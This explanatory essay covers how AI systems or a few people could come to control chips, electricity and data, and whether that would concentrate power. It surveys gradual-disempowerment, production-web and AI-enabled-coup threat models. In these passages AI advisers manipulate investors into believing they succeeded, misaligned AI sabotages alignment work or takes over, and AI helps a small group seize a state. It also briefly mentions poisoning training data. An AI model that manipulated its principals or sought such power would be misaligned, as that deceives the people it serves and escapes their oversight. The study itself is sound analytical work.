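# How AI systems could come to control compute, electricity and data, and what that would mean for the concentration of power

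## What it means to control the inputs to AI

Besides skilled staff and money, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need compute, electricity and data. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation these supply. Electricity powers the chips, and the models learn from the data. All three are scarce enough to need rationing, and at present people do the rationing. A chip manufacturer decides whose order to fill first, a grid operator decides which data centre to connect first, and a publisher decides which developers can license its archive.

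Controlling an input to AI, such as chips, electricity or data, means being able to decide who gets it and for what use. Nobody can build AI without these inputs, so whoever controls them also has a say in who builds it. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, could take over these decisions.

### Compute

The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. Its customers run fabrication plants, or fabs. A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that money is not enough, because the process also depends on know-how that rivals struggle to copy. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates fabrication.

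Most firms that design AI chips don't own the factories that make them. Nvidia, the largest of these firms, sends its designs to TSMC. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the remaining steps as wafer and memory production, packaging, testing, assembly into servers, networking and, finally, operation by a cloud company. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are involved at both the first and last steps because they design chips for their own data centres. Many AI developers own no chips and rent them from a cloud company.

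Some stages of the supply chain are choke points, with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. The choke point that limits production most can change. An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and a step called advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that packaging, which TSMC performs, held up production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded, and the shortage shifted to memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Epoch expected that shortage to last through 2027. Logic was easier to get, even though TSMC makes most of it, because AI chip designers could outbid phone and PC makers for the same kind of wafer. Epoch estimates that the four largest American AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's packaging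 and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

When chips are scarce, leading fabs put their largest customers first, according to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), which advises newcomers to use older manufacturing processes and reserve capacity early. Some large buyers have also reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines to go in them.

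Refined minerals come even earlier in the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each layer of the chain and found it mildest among AI models and cloud services and most severe towards the raw materials. China produces nearly all the world's primary gallium, a metal that accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. Akimitsu uses gallium to show that the supplier of such an input can do far more harm by refusing to sell it than by raising its price. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price would add only 0.01% to that cost, but a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip at any price. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024.

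### Electricity

The electricity chain is shorter. Plants generate power, the grid carries it, and contracts set who may draw it, how much, and on what terms. No single company controls generation. The delay comes from connecting to the grid. Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator in the United States now waits about five years for a connection, up from less than two in 2008, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build.

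Data centres also have to wait, often for a public authority to let them connect to the grid. By August 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for over 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the highest demand it had ever met, and about 90% of that was for data centres. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) announced that no data centre project in the queue could move forward until regulators had audited all of them. Each developer had to disclose, among other things, who owns the project and who holds controlling interests in it. In practice, the state's utility commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which still advised developers to treat the audit as a condition of getting connected and financed. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton,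 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Federal regulators also told most grid operators in June to write new connection rules for data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

Application requirements also limit who can join the queue for a grid connection. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* applies to sites that would draw more than a set threshold, normally 75 megawatts. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, commit money towards the transmission lines and prove a legal right to the land. An AI agent seeking a connection would therefore need a person or company to hold the land for it.

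Developers with enough capital can avoid some of the wait by generating their own electricity. Patel (2026), writing in the trade magazine *POWER*, describes a Google site that pairs a data centre with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar, storage and gas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of the seven American sites in Stargate, the $500 billion building programme for the AI developer OpenAI, will burn gas on the premises. This probably saves time but raises the cost.

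### Data

Data comes from more varied sources. Public text, such as web pages and books, was the first large one. Usage records show how people respond to a product and where it fails. Proprietary records, such as a hospital's case files or a company's code, stay with whoever collected them unless a developer makes a deal for access. AI models now produce a growing share of the data. They write synthetic data that other models learn from, and they help create training tasks. These tasks are exercises for a model to practise on, with a built-in check of its answers.

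*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces who supplies whom by extracting relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mercor find, prepare and label data for developers. Scale AI had done this work for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which compete with one another, when Meta invested about $14 billion in it. Developers also improve their models with data from people's use of their products, so a developer with many users gets data that others cannot simply buy. Rights holders and courts control access to published text. The documents include a Munich court's finding that OpenAI infringed copyright in training its models, and a suit in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of illegally downloading more than 20,000 songs.

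Data has no single supplier comparable to ASML. Cen and colleagues found that, among compute, models and data, relationships were most concentrated in compute and least concentrated in data, though they counted reported relationships and not the money or volume behind them. A developer that can make synthetic training data needs fewer outside data suppliers, but it needs chips and electricity to make that data.

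### Four kinds of control at one data centre

Several parties can control the same data centre at once. One example is OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, the largest Stargate site so far and, by Epoch AI's ranking, the third-largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its computing equipment at 824 megawatts in November 2026, with as much compute as a million Nvidia H100 chips and a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

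Ownership is the most familiar kind of control, and at Abilene it is already split among several companies. The infrastructure company Crusoe developed the site in a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas*. The cloud company Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years, according to a press report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. An owner can sell an asset or decline to renew a lease, but the lease binds both owner and tenant until it expires.

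Delegated management is the authority to run something on an owner's behalf. The manager works within the owner's instructions and can be replaced, at least formally. The Decoder reported that Crusoe operates the facility, so its co-investors have a stake in a site they do not run. An AI agent that scheduled computing jobs or bought electricity at a site like this would have this kind of control without any change in ownership.

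A company that supplies an essential input has power over its customers, but how much depends on their alternatives. OpenAI needs somewhere to run its models, which gives Oracle some power over it. OpenAI had earlier relied on Microsoft alone and, according to press reports, turned to Oracle because Microsoft could not supply enough capacity. Developers also depend on their customers, since a developer with a half-built campus needs a tenant. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Microsoft took an expansion next door after OpenAI turned it down. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* says Nvidia and Meta had reportedly shown interest too. With several companies interested in the next few hundred megawatts, Crusoe, the developer, did not depend much on any one of them.

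Whoever can reach the machines and the switches has physical possession. At Abilene, that is primarily the people on site, but the grid's operators also have a switch, because the site gets some of its electricity from the grid and the rest from gas plants on the premises. The Texas law requires utilities to have a procedure for cutting off very large customers in an emergency, and any necessary equipment must be in place before the customer connects. The rule applies only to loads connected after 2025, and two of Abilene's eight buildings were running before then. A site that generates its own electricity is also harder to shut down from outside.

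Some of these kinds of control would be much easier for AI systems to gain than others. Management requires only an owner's permission, and dependence can grow without anyone deciding on it. Ownership would require either a change in the law or a person or company willing to hold title on an AI system's behalf, and possession would require robots or cooperative people. Much of the disagreement about AI and the inputs is over whether management and dependence would eventually lead to ownership and possession.

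### Power, its concentration and lock-in

Controlling a data centre falls far short of controlling a society. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a short conceptual framework by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, connects the two. It defines power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours", even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Under both definitions, a cloud company that allocates chips as its customers wish controls an input, but it demonstrates power only if it can keep allocating them as it likes when customers object.

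Power concentration is a shift of that ability towards one actor or a few. Stead and Hobbs call it "extreme" only when it has three components. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. One route they list is uneven access to chips and data centres. Second, the actor uses that power to severely disempower most people, for example by dictating terms to governments and industries that cannot function without its infrastructure. The third component is lock-in, where the result becomes entrenched as "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

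The definition is demanding because all three conditions must hold. A company that owned every AI chip and rented them to anyone on fair terms would meet the first condition but fail the second. The Texas governor can delay a whole industry's grid connections but fails the third condition, because courts can overrule a governor and voters can remove one. The definition also has a gap, because it requires an actor who gains power. If people gradually lost their influence to many AI systems, none of which ended up in charge, the majority could be just as powerless and the loss just as permanent, but no actor would have acquired the power.

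Three kinds of actor could hold this power: AI systems themselves, the people who own or command them (executives, shareholders or a ruler with a loyal automated staff), and states. The first fits Stead and Hobbs's framework awkwardly, because they treat AI as what empowers an actor, and here the AI would also be the actor. States are easy to overlook in a map of who supplies whom. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they sit in the supply chain, TSMC came first, Crusoe third, and American federal agencies, as buyers, close to the bottom. But the ranking left out regulation, through which Texas could delay data centres it neither owns nor supplies.

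Writers on the subject disagree mainly about who would end up controlling compute, electricity and data. Some expect that competition will leave these inputs with firms run by AI systems, without anyone planning it. Some think a few people or companies will control them through obedient AI, while others think AI systems will acquire them for their own purposes. Still others expect governments, courts and owners to keep the control they have now.

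## The view that competition will hand the inputs to AI-run firms

People could lose control of chips, electricity and data without anyone seizing them. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may work faster and more cheaply than one whose managers approve every decision. If it does, its rivals have to delegate too or lose business. Once enough firms have delegated, AI systems decide which fab to build, which electricity contract to sign and which developer gets the next batch of chips. Nobody has to intend this outcome, and the AI systems need not be hostile or even disobedient.

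### From the ascended economy to the production web

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, described an early version of this view in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first everyone involved wants something besides profit. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, and a parent buys a car to drive a child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a management program. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the customers change too, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each replacement makes business sense, but the company ends up serving no person's purpose.

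In the simplest case, one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and they sell to each other. The pair could keep expanding without a single human customer, though Alexander doubted that such a loop would form except by accident. People fund the first companies and buy their products, and later companies exist to supply the earlier ones, so people should remain the "stockholders of last resort". But Alexander thought that in a long chain of companies, each might serve the next slightly badly, and the hundredth might no longer be doing what anyone wanted. Alexander did not expect this future, mainly because superintelligent AI would probably arrive too suddenly for an economy to develop around it.

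The post also suggests how an AI-run firm might obtain compute. Ride-hailing software could keep a small cut of each fare and offer it as a bounty to anyone who supplied the processing power to run the software. A government that wanted to ban the service would have no company to shut down.

Alexander's investors lose control because they are so far removed from how their money is used. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how investors could lose control even while holding shares directly. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, and wealth on paper is much easier to measure than effective control over resources. Christiano therefore expected investors to get less and less from owning shares in ever more profitable corporations. When they tried to use their profits to change something, their AI advisers would manipulate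 them into believing they had succeeded. A shareholder in a chip company could see the share price rise for years and have no real say in who received the chips.

In Christiano's account, people really would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Some states might "really put on the brakes", but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

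Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, made competition itself the cause. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of a "production web", which begins when companies buy software that advises managers and then replaces them. The most automated companies make deals fastest. Soon those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. Together these firms need nothing from outside. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. The courts do little to stop them, because American antitrust law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are getting wonderful products at very low prices. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines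 do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch told the story three ways, all with the same ending. In one version, companies automate management before engineering, and in another they automate engineering first. In the last version, banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and the stricter countries have to follow or lose significance. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. For example, a group walking to a restaurant will get there whoever is in front, and anyone who wanders off will catch up. If Critch is right, making one company's AI safe or shutting that company down would achieve little, because a competitor would take its place.

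The weakest part of the story is the claim that the firms would stop serving their shareholders. An AI manager that worked for the shareholders could compete as hard as any other and still pay them. One explanation for why firms would stop serving them is that regular board meetings slow a firm down. Boards under pressure ask for fewer meetings, so the AI manager acts more often on its own reading of what the board wants, and small errors in that reading go uncorrected. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but a firm that did so alone would fall behind. This explanation is plausible, but the story then also requires that the AI systems misread their owners at least slightly and that the owners fail to reach an agreement that would benefit all of them.

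### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, the most developed version of the argument. The title refers to humans losing influence step by step, without any seizure of power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

Kulveit and colleagues start their economic argument with the reasons markets serve people. Companies need workers, so they have to pay people. Workers spend most of their pay, so companies also have to make things that people want. People can influence the system deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but its need for their work protects them even when they don't try to influence it. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to underrate because nobody has seen an economy without it.

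The protection weakens once AI can do the work. Pascual Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, modelled an economy in which compute can perform all economically valuable work. Wages in this model settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same job, rather than falling to zero. If an AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour and can do an hour's bookkeeping in that time, a human bookkeeper could charge about $2.50 an hour. Labour's share of national income still falls towards zero, because growth comes from adding compute, and the supply of workers cannot keep up.

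Some economists expect comparative advantage to preserve more of the value of human work. Even someone who is better at everything has limited hours and gains by leaving some tasks to others. Kulveit replied in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that an AI system's hours are not limited in the same way, since its operator can start another copy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) Comparative advantage would still hold in theory, but the wage it supported could be too low to justify the trouble of employing anyone.

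Firms next hand investment and purchasing decisions to AI. An AI system that can compare thousands of suppliers in a minute loses most of its advantage if it has to wait for a person to approve each order. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and expect those who resist to eventually lose out to those who do not. Firms then sell more to other firms and less to households, so they have less reason to make what households want. A growing share of the economy's output can go into chips, power plants and factories that mainly serve other automated firms.

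Changes outside the economy make this harder to stop. Companies that profit from automation can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI firms depends less on its citizens. People who wanted to use the state to protect their economic position might therefore have already lost influence over it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and decisions shrinks, even if they live better than before. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share would fall to a fiftieth of what it was. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need to live.

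People with a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be very comfortable, as long as the things they need stay affordable. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would be priced out, because AI systems need some of the same things and could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

### Could a chip outbid a household for electricity?

A calculation with round numbers illustrates how this might work for electricity. Take an accelerator, a chip built for AI, that draws 1.4 kilowatts and rents for $2.50 an hour. Everything except electricity, including the purchase of the chip, costs its owner $1.80 an hour. That leaves $0.70 to pay for 1.4 kilowatt-hours:

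($2.50 − $1.80) ÷ 1.4 kWh = $0.50 per kWh

The chip's owner breaks even at 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, and so could bid almost three times the roughly 18 cents that an American household pays. At 18 cents, electricity costs the owner about 25 cents an hour, a tenth of the chip's rent, so a price rise that would hurt a family might hardly affect a data centre. A home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $450 at the owner's break-even price, compared with $162 now.

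The comparison uses the tariff households pay now, but most would pay far more to keep the lights and the refrigerator on. They can only do so if they have the income, so the danger from outbidding depends on what happens to wages and to the ownership of capital. The household tariff also includes the cost of local power lines, which a large data centre may not use.

High bids also attract new supply. If data centres will pay 50 cents, investors have a strong reason to build power plants, and prices should fall as these open. But the wait for a grid connection is about five years, and households could face high prices in the meantime. Regulators can protect them by setting household tariffs separately or by making data centres pay for the lines and plants they need. In an emergency, rules like the one in Texas allow utilities to cut off very large customers, however much those customers would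 have paid.

The result is also very sensitive to the rental rate. If the rent fell from $2.50 to about $2.05, the owner could afford only 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and would lose the advantage over the household. At $2.00 the limit is 14 cents. Rents for any particular chip tend to fall as better ones come out, though a newer chip may also earn more from each kilowatt-hour. Falling rents would not free the electricity at once, because they would discourage new purchases long before they led owners to switch off the chips they already have. Suppose that $1.30 of the $1.80 is the price of the chip, spread over its life. An owner who has already bought the chip cannot recover that money by switching it off, and at the original rent would keep running it at any electricity price up to $1.43 per kilowatt-hour.

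So chip owners can sometimes outbid households for electricity, at least for a few years and where regulators allow it. This doesn't yet mean AI systems are outbidding people, because the profit in the example goes to the chip's owner. If the owner is a pension fund, the profit helps pay for people's retirement.

### Do the owners stay in charge?

The economist Tyler Cowen raised the question of ownership within days of the paper's release, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). Developers were already copying the Chinese AI model DeepSeek very cheaply, so he expected AI to be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human owners and many checks and balances. He also saw no reason to think that AI systems would collude against humanity. Any individual would be helpless if the rest of society combined against them, but this rarely happens, and AI systems in China and America seem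 unlikely to work together.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that the argument does not involve collusion. Mowshowitz imagines a world in which everyone owns a very capable and obedient AI system. People who let their systems gather resources and act on their own would outcompete those who insist on staying involved, so everyone would be under pressure to give up control. Competition between AI systems creates this pressure, so Cowen's checks and balances would not relieve it. Mowshowitz also expects many people to choose to make their AI systems fully independent, so that nobody owns them.

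Mowshowitz is right about collusion, but the point about ownership still holds. The researcher Tom Davidson developed it furthest in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Competition may force owners to stop supervising their assets, but it does not force them to give the assets up. An owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it and still receive the profits. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, their number can grow so quickly that competition among them may push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them. Governments could tax anything above that.

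Competition does favour owners who spend less, though. For example, two firms of equal size might each earn 20% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other pays a quarter of its profits to shareholders, who spend the money. After 30 years the second firm has only 22% of their combined capital. If many firms had no shareholders to pay, they could come to own most chips and power plants by growing faster. But if the second firm paid out only 1% of its profits, it would still have about 49% after 30 years. In a rich economy, 1% might be enough for its owners to live very well. Owners can also reinvest everything now and spend later. So competition alone does not push people out of ownership very strongly unless they need to consume a large part of what they earn.

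Kulveit objects that this reasoning takes ownership for granted. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, he points out that a property right is often a row in a database that a state or corporation maintains, and that it has force only as long as the state is able and willing to enforce it. Economic models usually assume that property is secure and that only people consume and own capital. Kulveit thinks advanced AI could undermine these assumptions, along with the assumption that people know what they want. Compared with far more capable AI systems, adults might be like five-year-olds, whose parents can change their wishes just by showing them something new.

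Property already depends on the state, so it isn't obvious that AI makes it less secure. If the state fails to enforce property rights, a worker who loses their savings still has a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income. This is a good reason to think that losing ownership would be worse in an automated economy, but it does little to show that people will lose it.

Some owners in history did lose out. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats once owned all the land and had all the political connections, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once held absolute power and became figureheads. The aristocrats are the better example, because they kept their titles and most stayed rich while the economy outgrew them, which is relative disempowerment in the paper's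 sense. The kings lost power through open conflict rather than quiet competition. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II fled abroad. Both the aristocrats and the kings lost out to other humans.

Davidson thinks other people would win this time too. Most people might lose their influence, but those who own capital or run the leading states and AI companies would have obedient AI to warn them before they lost theirs, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

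He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long enough. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AI systems are aligned enough not to seize power but too misaligned to protect their owners' interests. The process would take years, during which millions of AI systems could be working on alignment. Davidson expects them either to solve the problem or to be so misaligned that they sabotage the work, in which case people would face a takeover.

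Davidson did find one version of the argument more convincing than he had expected. In this version, agreement is difficult because there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue some aims of their own, partly because those who use such systems most freely get ahead. Sceptics keep their investments, but they start fewer AI companies and own a smaller share of the economy each year. People give up control because their beliefs have changed to suit their incentives. This version therefore depends more on culture than on the economics of ownership, and Kulveit and colleagues had always treated culture as part of the same process.

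### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He found that in both, each loss of human influence leads to further losses, and hardly anything counteracts them. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The scenarios draw on systems theory, which he thinks describes conflict poorly, and so they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

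Past societies resisted new machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People already oppose AI, and some of them target its inputs. Jedlička mentions the Hollywood writers' strike for rules on the use of AI, and attempts to poison training data by planting material that spoils the models trained on it. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the loom-breakers did.

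These examples are better evidence that people fight back than that fighting back works. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that protests against AI are too small to stop its spread. Likewise, the grid operator kept processing data centre projects after the Texas governor announced the halt.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also answers part of the objection. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and reply that economic, cultural and political pressure would weaken each attempt. They also expect automated security forces to make a revolution harder. Jedlička considers this treatment of conflict too brief, and it is less detailed than their account of the economy. But in his own analysis, workers at AI companies, infrastructure providers and others who live off the industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to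 defend it. In Critch's last version of the production web, governments likewise cannot shut the companies down without a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

Jedlička also rejects the idea that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the economy and AI. He expects these differences to last and the paths to diverge. Christiano and Critch assumed that countries that hold back will fall behind and either give in or stop mattering. That may be true of a country that only buys AI, but one that supplies something the others cannot replace, as the Netherlands does through ASML's lithography machines, is better placed to hold back and still matter.

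Jedlička's alternative is a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, possibly before it exists. Such a break could slow or stop AI. He gives no probability, does not claim to have a predictive model, and accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment. Events might even follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He adds that if the authorities then suppressed the unrest, the existing order could come out stronger.

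## The view that a few people or firms will hold the inputs

Many writers expect people to keep control of chips, electricity and data, but only very few people. Critics of the technology industry think this has already happened. In their view, the companies that own the cloud, the chips and the data decide who can build AI, and would still do so if AI never improved again. Researchers who study extreme concentration of power worry more that better AI could let presidents and chief executives carry out their decisions without the thousands of people they now need.

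### How the cloud companies keep their customers

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) makes the industry critics' case at length. The report comes from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that opposes the industry's current direction. In 2023, newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had seemed ready to disrupt the market. Two years later, OpenAI had Microsoft's backing, Anthropic had Amazon's and Google's, and Inflection's chief executive was running Microsoft's AI division. The report concludes that AI has mostly strengthened companies that were already dominant.

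The newcomers needed compute, which the cloud companies had. One chapter of the report, *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, describes the bargain between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI got computing at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, it promised to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and give Microsoft a share of its revenue (20% in 2025). OpenAI later won the right to rent compute from other companies, but it still owed Microsoft the money.

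A cloud company can also profit whichever AI product succeeds, because every answer a chatbot gives uses computing that someone has to pay for. If chips are scarce, the company can ration them. If models become cheaper to run, its costs fall and people use AI more. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the argument that cheap models benefit the companies that own data centres and control access to customers.

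Several of these companies are vertically integrated, meaning they run successive stages of the same supply chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains its Gemini models and puts them into its search engine, where people's use of them generates more data. A rival with a better model might have to rent computing from Google and find another way to reach Google's users. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that integration can also save money and make products work together better. But integration can make a market look more varied than it is, because the dozen models a customer can choose from might all run on the same company's machines.

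Leaving a cloud provider is difficult because customers build their data, security procedures and staff training around it. Suppose a hospital group pays its provider $10 million a year, and moving to a rival would cost a one-time $6 million. If the group plans three years ahead, the move adds $2 million a year, so a rival with an equally good service would have to charge less than $8 million a year to win its business. The existing provider can therefore charge up to 25% more than the rival and keep the customer. New customers don't have these switching costs, so providers have a reason to offer them generous terms at the start.

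Competition campaigners accuse the companies of raising these costs deliberately. One of them, the Open Markets Institute, found that the three largest providers use opaque prices, charge customers different amounts for the same service and make switching harder than it needs to be, according to The Nation (2025). On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers", making them the first cloud services to come under the European Union's Digital Markets Act (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It also found that proprietary technical features make it difficult to change provider, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

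The two companies have six months to make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between the software services on their clouds. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, notes that the Commission is still investigating how well the Act suits cloud computing. The decision supports the critics' account of how customers become dependent. It also means that a public authority can give the owners orders, and whether they can avoid following those orders will show how much power they have.

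Large technology companies have a similar advantage when they buy electricity. Utilities compete to attract data centres by offering special rates, often in confidential contracts, and may recover the discount from other customers. The AI Now Institute says that large customers typically commit to a minimum of only about two years, although the new lines and plants that utilities build last for decades. If a data centre leaves early, households may have to pay for those lines and plants. The institute blames data centres for a 37% rise in household bills in Georgia in under two years, but those bills also included the cost of two new nuclear reactors.

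Some of the institute's other claims now look wrong. In 2025 it wrote that AI had no profitable uses and that none were in sight. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The institute's argument about ownership doesn't depend on the mistaken claim and may even be stronger without it, since a profitable AI industry makes its suppliers more important.

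Still, power over customers is far less than the power over a whole society that Stead and Hobbs have in mind. Marciniak describes something in between, which he calls private governance. A company's terms of service can work like public rules when people need the service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the company makes decisions and have nobody to appeal to. A university that loses its cloud account mid-project is in roughly this position. But the cloud companies compete with one another, rely on courts to enforce their contracts and employ hundreds of thousands of people who could refuse to help with something outrageous.

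### Who decides inside the company

If a company holds an input, we still need to know who makes the company's decisions. Normally, whoever owns most of the shares can choose the board. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates control of the company from majority ownership, as described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public.

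Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public. A single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and the seven co-founders hold it through a holding company of their own. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would not affect that vote. If they together owned 10% of the company, for example, they would keep 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote. The arrangement ends only once the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

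The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the founders, chooses most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the structure may protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, though it also leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group. Other shareholders could own nearly all of the company and still be unable to outvote that group on most matters.

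Anthropic rents much of the compute it uses, so controlling the company is not the same as controlling that compute. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the filing, and Mowshowitz put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's leaders can decide what the chips do during a lease, but they need the chips' owners to agree to renew it. They also need their employees to run the company and, on Mowshowitz's reading, to overrule the trust.

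### Doing without other people's cooperation

The need for employees has long limited leaders' power, because employees can resign, strike, leak documents or refuse an order. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could remove this limit. A leader with enough AI workers would no longer have to persuade many people that a plan was acceptable.

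On this view, as in the gradual scenarios, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. Small groups could also attempt projects that used to require a large staff. Some groups would benefit more than others, because companies already use some models internally without releasing them and may restrict access further as models become more dangerous. An AI developer that automated its own research might also pull ahead of its competitors. Inside such a company, automation could leave a few executives directing millions of AI systems, with hardly any employees able to object.

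*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to the seizure of a government. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation. Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two are not independent support for the idea. In an AI-enabled power grab, a small group seizes an institution by using AI systems where it once needed many people's cooperation. A state is the most important such institution, and the armed forces are the most direct way to take one.

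Small groups have carried out coups before. The profile cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Neither group could have defeated the rest of the army, but they succeeded because it did not intervene, whether out of fear of bloodshed or because each officer was waiting to see what the others would do. So the leader of a coup needs a few people to act while many more hesitate. AI could do the work of those few people, and it could help to confuse everyone else for long enough for the coup to succeed.

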